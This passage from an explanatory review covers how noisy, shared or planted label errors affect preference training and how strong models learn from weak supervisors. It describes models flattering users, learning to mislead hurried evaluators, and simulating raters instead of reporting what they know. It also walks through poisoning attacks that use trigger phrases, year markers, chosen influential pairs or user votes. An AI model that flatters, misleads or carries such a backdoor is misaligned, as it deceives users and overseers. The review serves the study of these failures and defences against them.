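Afsharrad and colleagues also checked whether the model had memorized its training ratings. The more ratings they corrupted, the worse the model predicted them. If it had simply memorized the corrupted ratings, it would have kept predicting them well. It may still have memorized some. In a related test with uncorrupted ratings, the method predicted the exact rating for 60% of training pairs but only 30% of new ones.

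### A study that found no harmless level of noise

Zhu and Kang (2026) reached a much less reassuring conclusion in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Their experiments used this method instead of preference pairs. A model writes several answers to a question, and a program rewards those that match an answer key, so errors enter when the key is wrong.

Some earlier studies reported that models learned mathematics almost as well from answer keys that were all wrong as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang examined a dataset from one of these studies and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had missed correct answers written in a different format. Zhu and Kang removed the correct answers, which left 12,769 problems with wrong keys, and trained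 Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, on different mixtures of right and wrong keys.

Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answer keys rose. Averaged over five benchmarks, it fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Zhu and Kang found no error rate low enough to be harmless. Training on entirely wrong keys improved the model no more than rewarding it only for putting its answer in the right format.

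The wrong keys were mistakes that Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself had made, not arbitrary numbers, so the model was likely to repeat them during training and be rewarded. It received 149% more reward on average with the wrong keys than with correct ones, and it explored fewer alternatives. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop".

Human errors also reduced accuracy. Zhu and Kang corrected errors in 372 of 600 examples (62%) from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Models trained on the corrected examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate than models trained on the originals.

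### Do these results conflict?

Training with checkable rewards can also tolerate random errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to write short programs and randomly reversed the results of the tests that determined its reward. In the main experiment, they reversed all the results for a problem at once, and drew new random errors each time the model returned to it. With error rates up to 20%, average performance stayed within 1 point of training without errors. It stayed within about 2 points at 30%, but dropped substantially at 40%.

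With a true reward r and a flip rate p, the expected reward in this experiment is (1−2p)r + p, which has the same form as the formula for preference labels. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) generalizes the factor 1−2p to checkers that make one kind of mistake more often than the other. It defines J as the share of correct answers that a checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, summarizes the results: models learned when J was above zero, learned nothing at zero, and collapsed below it. At the same J, accepting wrong answers did more damage than rejecting correct ones.

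Plesner and colleagues' findings at low error rates are compatible with Zhu and Kang's. Zhu and Kang measured a loss of 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys. Plesner and colleagues measured a loss of less than 1 point at error rates up to 20%, but at 20% their margin of error includes losses of up to 2.9 points. Neither study shows that a small number of errors is harmless.

An error rate also means different things in the two studies. If Plesner and colleagues reverse half of all test results at random, the results carry no information about any problem. If half the answer keys in Zhu and Kang's data are wrong, the other half still reward correct answers every time. But each wrong key gives the same false answer whenever the model returns to the question, so further training cannot average out the error. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the two studies do not contradict each other, because the structure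 of errors matters more than their rate.

Some models tolerate random errors better than others. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards for 40% of the questions reversed, compared with 76% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed.

Like the wrong answers in Zhu and Kang's answer keys, a wrong preference label stays the same on every pass through the dataset. But a rater's slip is unrelated to what the model has already learned, and correct labels on similar pairs can outweigh it. Correct labels would offer less protection if they came from an AI judge that shared misconceptions with the model in training, because the judge's errors would recur across similar pairs and match the model's own.

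## What happens when raters share a mistake or someone plants one?

Random errors average out because most labels still favour the better answer. If most raters make the same mistake, most labels favour the worse answer, and collecting more of them only reinforces the mistake in the model.

### Why more labels do not help

When most raters share a mistake, adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong, even though larger panels protect against random slips. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer the flattering answer about antibiotics (B) to the accurate one (A). A single rater chosen at random picks B 70% of the time, the majority of an 11-rater panel picks it 92% of the time, and the majority of a 101-rater panel almost always does.

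The scores that best fit these labels put B ahead of A by log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Ten times as many labels would make the estimate of this gap more precise but wouldn't close it. A reward model that gives B a 70% chance of winning has an average penalty of 0.61 per label. One that correctly gives A a 90% chance has a penalty of 1.64, more than the 0.69 for scoring both answers equally, so training pushes the scores away from the truth.

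Tuning a language model on these labels can turn a 70% majority into near-unanimity. At its theoretical optimum, DPO multiplies the odds of writing B rather than A by

$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model writes B 20% of the time and A otherwise. The setting β controls how strongly tuning resists drift from the starting model. With β at 1, the tuned model would write B 37% of the time. With β at 0.1, a common setting, it would write B 99.9% of the time, even though three in ten raters preferred A.

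### Raters who reward agreement

Sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is wrong, is a well-studied mistake of this kind. An early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023), found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities (cited in Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, 2026).

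Newer experiments have found a similar effect when users score a model rather than choose between pairs of answers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones, both in hypothetical scenarios and in live conversations. They also trusted the sycophantic model's competence and integrity more.

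Two experiments from late 2026 suggest that people dislike bluntness more than they enjoy open flattery. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an objective assistant, an ordinary one and two sycophantic ones. Participants found the objective assistant the least respectful. The ordinary assistant had the highest average scores for satisfaction (4.41, compared with 3.76 for the objective one) and trust. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) varied replies from critical to extremely flattering. Perceived warmth peaked at the middle level, where replies were supportive but balanced, and in most conditions fell when replies became openly sycophantic. If paid raters react the same way, their labels may teach a model to soften or skip corrections more than to flatter openly, and developers could easily miss that.

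The problem has already affected a commercial model. OpenAI disclosed that training on user feedback had unexpectedly made a model unacceptably sycophantic (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, *LLM Hypnosis*, 2025).

Shapira and colleagues worked out when biased labels produce a sycophantic model. They assumed a reward model trained on unlimited data, which rules out bad luck in sampling as the cause. For a prompt that contains a false belief, they compared answers that agree with the belief to answers that correct it. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, agreeing answers receive the higher average score exactly when this quantity is positive:

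$$\text{average of } \log \frac{P}{1-P}$$

Here P is the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer in a comparison. Light training on the scores then makes the model more sycophantic.

Corrections can score higher on average even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose a model can agree with the user or give one of ten equally likely corrections. Nine are clumsy, and 60% of raters prefer agreement to each of them. The tenth is tactful, and 99% of raters prefer it to agreement. Agreement wins nine of the ten comparisons, but the average log-odds in its favor are (9 × 0.41 − 4.60)/10, or about −0.09. The corrections score higher on average because the strong preference for the tactful one outweighs the weak preferences for agreement over the others.

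Shapira and colleagues showed that training has little to amplify if the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief, but strong training weakens this protection. In the antibiotics example with β at 0.1, a model that flattered 1% of the time before training would do so 98% of the time afterward.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreeing with a mistaken user above correcting them. They used factual questions in which the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with the reward models. The correcting answers had the higher average score on most prompts, but the agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30–40%.

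The researchers had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the score gaps predicted, choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on prompts where agreement scored higher and less sycophantic on the others.

Raters may favour agreement with the user, either out of politeness or because they share the user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that shared belief has the strongest effect when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as happens with user feedback. If they are right, having someone else judge the answers would remove part of the bias, but not the part that comes from misconceptions both people hold.

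### Reporting the truth or predicting the rater

A model may have learned from its training documents that antibiotics do not cure colds and still score the flattering answer higher, because the score predicts how raters will judge an answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explores this gap between what a model has learned and what it outputs.

In their thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people judge its plans by the predicted camera footage. Some plans would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would look fine. To predict that footage, the system must have information about the tampering. The developers therefore train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on simple cases, where people are confident of the answer.

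Two different reporters could do well in this training. A "direct translator" puts what the system has worked out about the vault into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage. Their answers match whenever that person would be right. But if a thief fools the camera, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

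The same ambiguity affects preference labels. Suppose raters are right about 990 of 1,000 pairs and share a mistake about the other ten. A reward model that favours accurate answers fits only the 990 pairs, while one that predicts the raters' choices fits all 1,000, so the mistakes lead training to favour the second model. If the ten pairs were removed, both models would fit the labels equally well, and the outcome would depend on which one training tends to produce.

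*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns this argument into theorems. The theorems cover factual questions whose answers an evaluator marks as right or wrong, not preference pairs. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every agent that performs optimally in all situations will simulate the evaluator. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, training may still produce an agent that simulates the evaluator if the evaluator would make mistakes elsewhere.

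They illustrate this with an engineer who labels programs as correct or faulty. All the labels in the training data are right, but the engineer would miss subtle bugs in harder programs. A model trained on the labels might learn to recognize faulty programs or to predict the engineer's verdict. Its performance on the training data would be the same either way, but its labels for the harder programs would differ.

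The theorems apply to idealized agents, and real reward models do not perform optimally in all situations. The theorem about perfect feedback also assumes that training does not favour any one of the agents that do equally well on the training data. Actual training may favour accurate agents if the facts are easy to extract from what the model already knows, or agents that simulate the raters if the raters' habits are simpler to learn than the facts.

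Christiano and colleagues consider wrong labels the more manageable part of the problem. They suggest penalizing an answer only when a person is confident that it is wrong, having an AI critic point out what the person may have missed, and rechecking the few examples that influence the model most. They also argue that training could work despite a few errors if it already favoured the honest reporter. If training needed 10,000 examples to produce that reporter, the error rate would have to be well below 1 in 10,000. Roughly 4.5% of HH-RLHF is plainly mislabelled, which is hundreds of times that rate, though many of those errors may be slips that no simulator could predict. Another approach is to add information that ordinary labels lack, such as the descriptions of evaluators in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026).

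### Does RLHF teach models to mislead people?

If a reward model has learned what convinces raters, a language model trained on its scores might learn to convince them of falsehoods. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that this happened under a standard RLHF procedure. They trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then gave people a few minutes to judge whether each result was correct. RLHF made the models more convincing but no more accurate. People's false positive rate, the share of wrong results they accepted as correct, rose by 24.1% for the story questions and 18.3% for the programs.

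*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, December 2025) argues that faults in the training setup may explain much of this result. In the story task, the code gave the language model only a short opening passage from each story. Using GPT-4o as a judge, Chandna and colleagues estimated that 86–89% of these passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the story, so it could not verify answers and could only reward those that sounded plausible.

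Chandna and colleagues repeated the story experiment with a reward model trained on general human preferences. In the original setup, the reward model's scores again rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full stories, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process longer texts, and had the language model reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

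When Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but withheld the full stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of scores rising as accuracy fell did not return. Missing information explains why the model failed to become accurate, but the older model or the original prompts must also have contributed to that pattern. They did not test the change of model and the change of prompts separately.

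Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. They argued that withholding the story imitates a realistic judge, since people with little time cannot check a long document either. They added that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that they had neither instructed the models to deceive nor explicitly rewarded deception. They stand by their claim that the deception was unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentions these features.

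The reply is reasonable for a rater who cannot see the evidence, but the original paper presented its setup as standard RLHF, and the corrected experiment undermines that description. The corrected experiment suggests that RLHF can improve accuracy when the reward model has the information needed to check an answer. The critique is also incomplete, because Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming task or the tests with people, or retest the reward model that Wen and colleagues trained specifically for the story questions. They agree that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and question only how strongly this experiment demonstrates it.

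### How much corrupted data changes a model

Someone who plants errors can succeed even if honest raters outnumber them. If the errors appear only alongside a marker, such as a particular phrase in the prompt, few correct labels contradict them. A model can then fit both the honest and the planted labels by behaving badly only when the marker is present.

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested this on 21 language models, using DPO. In one experiment, they altered 3% of the pairs in HH-RLHF by adding a short phrase to the prompt and rewriting the chosen answer to mention a brand or a political topic. The corruption was therefore in the answer rather than in a reversed label. When the phrase appeared in new prompts, the average increase in mentions across four planted topics ranged from 0.7 percentage points in Yi-1.5-9b to 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14b. Larger models were not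 consistently less affected. Results also varied by topic within a single model, with mentions of Trump rising by 96 points in Llama-2-7b and mentions of Tesla by only 4.

Most models behaved almost normally when the phrase was absent, with mentions changing by less than 2 points, so an ordinary test would miss the problem. Llama-2-13b was an exception, with an average change of 7 points.

In another experiment, Fu and colleagues swapped the labels on 3,098 pairs, or 5% of UltraFeedback, so that the answer marked as better was worse in a particular quality. They then used a separate reward model to measure how far that quality fell when the phrase was present.

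| Quality that the swapped labels targeted | Smallest drop among the 21 models | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 21.2 | 57.7 |
| Following instructions | 15.3 | 46.9 |
| Truthfulness | 1.9 | 19.7 |
| Honesty | 0.2 | 11.6 |

Truthfulness and honesty were affected much less than helpfulness. This may be because a small amount of preference data changes how a model answers more easily than it changes what the model treats as true. The scoring model may also detect unhelpful answers more reliably than false ones.

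Paraphrases of the marker phrase also lowered helpfulness, though by much less. In Llama-3-8b, the original phrase lowered it by 48 points and six paraphrases by 2 to 19. Fu and colleagues also tried a marker that stated the current year. They corrupted pairs marked 2024 or 2025, left pairs marked 2022 or 2023 unchanged, and then tested years that did not appear in training.

| Year stated in the prompt | Pairs in training | Helpfulness of Llama-3-8b | Helpfulness of Qwen-1.5-14b |
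|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | None | 63.0 | 62.7 |
| 2021 | None | 63.0 | 62.7 |
| 2022 | Unchanged | 63.0 | 62.9 |
| 2023 | Unchanged | 63.2 | 63.1 |
| 2024 | Corrupted | 27.5 | 18.8 |
| 2025 | Corrupted | 27.2 | 17.9 |
| 2026 | None | 28.2 | 18.7 |
| 2027 | None | 32.1 | 18.7 |

The models had learned a general rule, roughly "be unhelpful after 2023", and applied it to years they had not seen in training. This also matters for context labels, because it shows that a model trained on preference pairs can associate a flaw with text in the prompt and extend the pattern to similar text. However, the text in this experiment separated good pairs from corrupted ones perfectly, which labels for real sources would rarely do.

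Fu and colleagues found that the effect grew exponentially with the share of corrupted data. In Llama-3-8b, each additional percentage point multiplied mentions of Tesla by about four. They conclude that even a minimal amount of corrupted data can change a model substantially, but by their formula, corrupting 0.1% of the pairs would raise mentions of Tesla only from about 0.06% of answers to 0.07%. The formula cannot be exact, since it predicts mentions of Tesla in 140% of Qwen-1.5-14b's answers when 5% of the pairs are corrupted.

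rDPO, a variant of DPO designed to handle random labelling errors, barely helped against planted ones. In a comparison of five training methods on HH-RLHF, planted errors lowered the targeted quality by an average of 30.0 points with DPO and 28.6 with rDPO. Even with IPO, the best of the five, the drop was 22.7 points.

### Choosing which labels to corrupt

Fu and colleagues had corrupted thousands of pairs, but far fewer can be enough. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, reversed labels in a dataset of 42,537 pairs about harmlessness and added a marker to the affected prompts. They compared reversing random pairs with reversing pairs selected for their influence on training. GPT-4 then rated the harmfulness of the trained model's answers on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the ratings for Llama 2 7B after five passes through the data:

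| Pairs corrupted | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Corrupting about 212 selected pairs, or 0.5%, had the same effect as corrupting about 1,700 random ones. The effect also depended on the number of passes, and after two, corrupting the selected 0.5% had made hardly any difference.

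Planting errors without a marker took far more data. Even when Pathmanathan and colleagues selected which pairs to reverse, they had to reverse 25% of the labels, more than 10,000 pairs, to match the effect of reversing 50% at random. Reversing 50% at random is equivalent to replacing every label with a coin toss. Correct labels protect a model quite well when they concern the same kind of prompt as the wrong ones, and the marker removes that protection.

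The result for 212 pairs also depends on knowing which model the developer is training. The most influential pairs for Llama 2 barely overlapped with those for the other two models in the study, Mistral and Gemma, so someone who didn't know the model would find it harder to choose influential pairs.

### False facts from user feedback

Ordinary users, like raters and contractors, could plant errors, because developers also train on users' votes. Hilel and colleagues tested whether such votes could teach Zephyr-7B-beta, a 7-billion-parameter model, about an invented animal called a wag. The votes were for or against single answers, not preference pairs, and the researchers used a training method designed for such votes.

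Their training set had 2,000 examples, 200 of them corrupted. When the researchers wrote the corrupted examples themselves, the model preferred the invented facts on 97% of test questions. When they could only enter prompts and vote on the model's responses, as a user would, the figure was 51% or 65%, depending on the prompts, compared with about 5% before training. The model's general knowledge scores hardly changed. Preference training can therefore teach a model false information as well as change its style.

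The researchers then planted false financial news, such as a 9% fall in the stock market in one day. They tested the model on pairs of true and false statements and measured how often it gave the false one a higher probability. With 2,000 ordinary examples, adding 1,000 corrupted ones raised this rate from 27% to 85%. With 10,000 ordinary examples, adding the same number of corrupted ones raised it from 32% to 73%. Using five times as much ordinary data reduced the damage, but most of it remained.

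Hilel and colleagues write that adding clean data does not neutralize the attack, but this holds only for the kind of clean data they used. Their clean data consisted of ordinary examples unrelated to the false news, and the model had already trained on those examples before the experiment, so they could dilute the corrupted votes but not contradict them. The experiment does not show how many correct votes on the same news would have reversed the damage.

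## Can a strong model see past a weak supervisor's mistakes?

When most raters share a mistake, collecting more of their labels doesn't correct it. The correction might come from the model itself, which may have learned from its training documents that antibiotics don't cure colds. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this idea at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They were concerned about future models that produce work people cannot reliably check, such as a million lines of complicated code. To study this with existing models, they used a small model in place of the human rater.

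### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

The researchers first trained a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples, which it did with some errors. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to find the accuracy it could reach with good supervision. They called this accuracy the ceiling.

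A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would be exactly as accurate as the supervisor. If it becomes more accurate, that is weak-to-strong generalization. Burns and colleagues measured it as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student is right 70% of the time, and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 10/20, or 50%. This is a net figure, so out of 100 questions, the student might have corrected 10 of the supervisor's 40 errors, or corrected 15 and added five of its own.

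The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but by very different margins:

| Task | Kind of data | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Questions with two possible labels | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students |
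| Chess puzzles | Best next move | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, and sometimes above 40% when student and supervisor were close in size |
| Reward modelling for ChatGPT | Preference pairs | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% |

The result for preference pairs is the weakest of the three and the hardest to interpret. The "correct" labels in that task were the choices of human raters, so a student that avoided a mistake the raters shared would be marked wrong. Random errors in the test labels matter less, because they move all three accuracies towards 50% by the same factor and so leave the PGR unchanged. Burns and colleagues list the gap between the language tasks and reward modelling as an open question.

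Before training the student on the weak labels, they trained it to predict the text of all the answers in the dataset, good and bad, without indicating which ones raters preferred. This narrowed the gap, raising the PGR by 10 to 20 points. When they also stopped training at the best moment, the PGR reached 30–40%, but finding that moment requires correct labels, which a developer in this position would not have.

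### A loss that lets the student disagree

For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues changed what the student was trained to match. The new target mixes the supervisor's label with the student's own current answer:

$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\times\text{supervisor's label} + \alpha\times\text{student's answer}$$

The student's answer counts as 1 if it leans towards true and 0 if it leans towards false. Suppose the supervisor gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, and the student leans towards true. With α at 0.75, the value for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.80, so training pushes the student towards its own answer. The weight α rises from zero over the first fifth of training, so the supervisor's labels have some influence before the student's answers count for much.

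This confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. Students also repeated fewer of their supervisors' errors. But the method reinforces the student's own predictions even when they are wrong, and it did slightly worse than ordinary training for small students. It also requires knowing roughly how often each label should occur, which is practical only for tasks with a few possible labels.

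### Reward models on unfamiliar datasets

A strong model can beat its weak supervisor on one dataset of preference pairs and still learn little that applies to other datasets. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on labels from much smaller ones. They used six public datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, and tested each large model on new pairs from its own dataset and on the other two datasets of the same kind.

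Gains on the student's own dataset often failed to carry over. One student from the Qwen family gained 1.48 points over its supervisor on Anthropic's harmlessness pairs, but only 0.52 points on another harmlessness dataset. Le and colleagues suspect that training on weak labels moves the student's internal representations towards quirks of the one dataset, so they added a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained representations. This method was the best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. Even with the penalty, one student was 2.61 points less accurate than its supervisor on an unfamiliar dataset.

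Their results also show a weakness of the PGR. One student had a PGR of 1,537.5%, although its score for transfer to another dataset was negative. The PGR can become this large when the supervisor is almost as good as the ceiling. For example, if the supervisor scores 80.0%, the ceiling is 80.1% and the student scores 81.5%, a gain of 1.5 points gives a PGR of 1,500%.

### Why the correct rule can be easier to learn

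Training rewards the student for matching every label, including the wrong ones. With unlimited data, a student that fitted the labels as well as possible would copy the supervisor exactly and have a PGR of zero. Students can still improve on their supervisors because real training is short, and a short run teaches whatever requires the least change to the model.

Pretraining makes some rules easy to learn. A large model pretrained on a lot of scientific text probably already has internal features that differ between true and false answers, so later training only has to connect them to the output. To copy a small model's errors, it would need a feature that identifies the questions that confuse a small model, which pretraining is unlikely to have produced. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller students did, even though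 they had more capacity to learn them.

In another test, they trained simple linear classifiers on the student models' internal features, using correct labels for some of the language tasks. The classifiers reached 72% accuracy on the original models' features and 78% after the models had been trained on weak labels. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Training on the flawed labels had thus made the correct answers easier to read from the models' internal features.

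The advantage of the correct rule can fade during training. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose, then fell well before the end of one pass through the data. Since the student had not yet seen any pair twice, it was starting to learn the supervisor's pattern of errors rather than memorizing particular labels.

### When the errors are easier to learn

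Burns and colleagues also built supervisors whose errors were easy or impossible to predict. In one test, with science questions and simple linear classifiers, the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could imitate it perfectly. The student barely improved on it. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the supervisor's, the student became much more accurate than its labels. In other tests they flipped the labels of the longest questions, and students learned this error much faster than they learned the errors of a real weak model.

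In the most extreme test, a sentence added to every prompt gave the supervisor's verdict and asked for the student's opinion. The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%. Even with the confidence loss, it fell from about 80% to 4.6%, with a wide margin of error. A provenance label would reveal less, because it names the rater rather than the verdict, but it could still make a rater's errors easier to predict.

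Human errors may be fairly easy for a strong model to imitate. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, including many popular misconceptions, so they may already have good features for predicting what a person would say. Burns and colleagues warn that their results could be too optimistic for this reason. Christiano and colleagues raised the same worry with their "human simulator".

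Their second warning is that pretraining data already contain many human answers to questions like those in the tests, whereas a future model's superhuman knowledge might be harder to draw out. They partly addressed this by testing two image models pretrained without labels. An older image classifier with 56.6% accuracy supervised the two models, which reached 60.7% and 64.2%, for PGRs of 58% and 42%. So a student can improve on its supervisor without having seen examples of the task during pretraining.

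### What theory says about regularization and overtraining

Several later papers prove when a student will beat its supervisor, using models simple enough to analyse. Their results depend on where the supervisor's errors come from.

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, begin with linear regression on random inputs, where the supervisor learns from noisy numbers. The supervisor and the student both use regularization, a penalty on large coefficients that keeps a model from fitting noise. The best penalty for the supervisor is the variance of the noise times the number of features, divided by the number of training examples. With a variance of 1, 500 features and 2,000 examples, that is 0.25. If the supervisor uses a smaller penalty, it fits some of the noise, and a student with a suitable penalty of its own can often remove part of that error.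 If the supervisor uses the best penalty or a larger one, no student with the same kind of penalty can beat it. The student can remove errors this way only if they come from noise, not if they come from a misconception.

The student can do more if it has information that the supervisor lacks. In the second model, pretraining has given the student a rough estimate of which combination of features matters, and the student's penalty is lighter on that combination. If the estimate is good enough, the student can beat even a supervisor with the best possible penalty.

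Their third model uses small neural networks and a task with an easy part and a hard part. They compare the task to talking in an unfamiliar language, which takes vocabulary (easy, but specific to the language) and reasoning (hard, but useful everywhere). The supervisor learns only the easy part. The student already has the hard part from pretraining, and after one step of training on the supervisor's labels it has both. The theorem covers only that one step, and Moniri and Hassani note that much more training could make the student forget the hard part. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) also attributes the gain to prior knowledge, but it studies reward models that learn a numerical reward directly rather than from preference pairs.

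However, a student doesn't always need prior knowledge to see past its supervisor's mistakes. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a student that starts from random weights. The supervisor is a linear network, and the student is a two-layer network that can represent patterns the supervisor cannot. Each example contains an easy clue, a hard clue or one of each, along with noise. The supervisor can use only the easy clues, so it labels examples with an easy clue correctly and guesses on the rest.

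A capable student can learn to recognize mistakes its supervisor misses if they often appear alongside mistakes the supervisor catches. Suppose a supervisor spots a bad medical answer only if it contains an obvious blunder, such as a drug that doesn't exist. If many of those answers also contain a subtle mistake in the dose, the student can learn from their correct labels that wrong doses are bad too. It can then recognize a wrong dose in answers that have no obvious blunder.

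Oh and colleagues ran a simulation in which 30% of examples had only hard clues, which limited the supervisor to about 85% accuracy. The outcome depended on how many examples it labelled for the student:

- With 75 examples, the student memorized them and did about as well as the supervisor on new ones.
- With 2,000, it also fitted every label eventually, but beat the supervisor on new examples.
- With 20,000, it became almost perfect early on, while still disagreeing with the wrong labels. Further training then made it worse.

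The decline in the last case happens because the student soon fits the correct labels well, after which they have little effect on training. The wrong labels on hard examples continue to affect it and gradually undo what the student learned. Oh and colleagues proved that the early success occurs, but they observed the decline without proving it. A test with altered images of handwritten digits gave a similar but much fainter pattern. The student was 1.4 points worse than its supervisor with 500 examples, 2.4 points better with 1,000 and 0.7 points better with 2,500. Some of these differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

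### Supervisors that make different mistakes

If a student gains from knowing things that its supervisor doesn't, it should gain less from a supervisor that resembles it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using 12 pairs of models on 15 of the language tasks from the original experiment. They measured similarity as the agreement between two models' answers beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, so the measure subtracts this overlap.

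The more similar the supervisor and student were before training, the less the student improved (r = −0.85). Much of this correlation reflects the gap in accuracy between them, and it shrank to −0.35 after Goel and colleagues controlled for that gap. Squaring these correlations shows that similarity accounts for about 72% of the variation in gains before the adjustment, and about 12% of the variation that the accuracy gap leaves unexplained. The remaining relationship is real but modest, and the study cannot show that similarity causes the smaller gains.

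Goel and colleagues also separated what the student already knew from what the supervisor taught it, by comparing the student with a copy trained on correct labels. The student was right on 71.9% of the questions that the copy got right and the supervisor got wrong, and on 42.2% of those that the supervisor got right and the copy got wrong. They attribute the second figure to knowledge passed on by the supervisor, but some of it may be luck, since two training runs of the same model will differ on borderline questions.

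This matters for preference data because AI judges now supply many of the labels. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. A strong AI judge may make fewer errors than a weak one, but the student is more likely to share the strong judge's errors and be unable to correct them.

### Learning when to trust the supervisor

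Another approach is to remove the supervisor's errors before the student sees them. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the labels were very bad (around 60% accurate), but not when they were 70–80% accurate.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, looked for a better signal inside the supervisor. They trained a small network to read the supervisor's internal state at the end of its answer and predict whether the answer was correct. The training took questions with known answers, but these could come from a different dataset. They then applied the network to unlabelled questions, kept the answers with the highest scores and trained the student on those. The table gives the students' accuracy for some of the larger gaps in size:

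| Task | Supervisor | Student before training | Trained on unfiltered labels | Trained on trusted labels | Trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Multiple-choice questions, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3 1.7B to 8B | 4.3% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
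| Chess puzzles, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 6.9% | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 28.5% | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

The paper calls the method "near-lossless", which is mostly fair for multiple-choice questions. In other rows, the filter adds little or leaves the student performing far worse than it does with correct labels. Students trained on unfiltered labels already did well in several cases, which fits the earlier finding that students can correct many errors on their own.

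Qwen3 did better at chess with trusted labels than with correct ones, which seems strange. Both sets had the same number of examples, but the filter that chose the trusted ones favoured easier puzzles. Matching only the puzzles' difficulty helped small students but not large ones, so difficulty is at most part of the explanation. A chess program also rated some supposedly wrong moves above the official solution. Replacing the trusted moves with the official ones lowered the largest student's accuracy slightly, from 44.1% to 43.6%.

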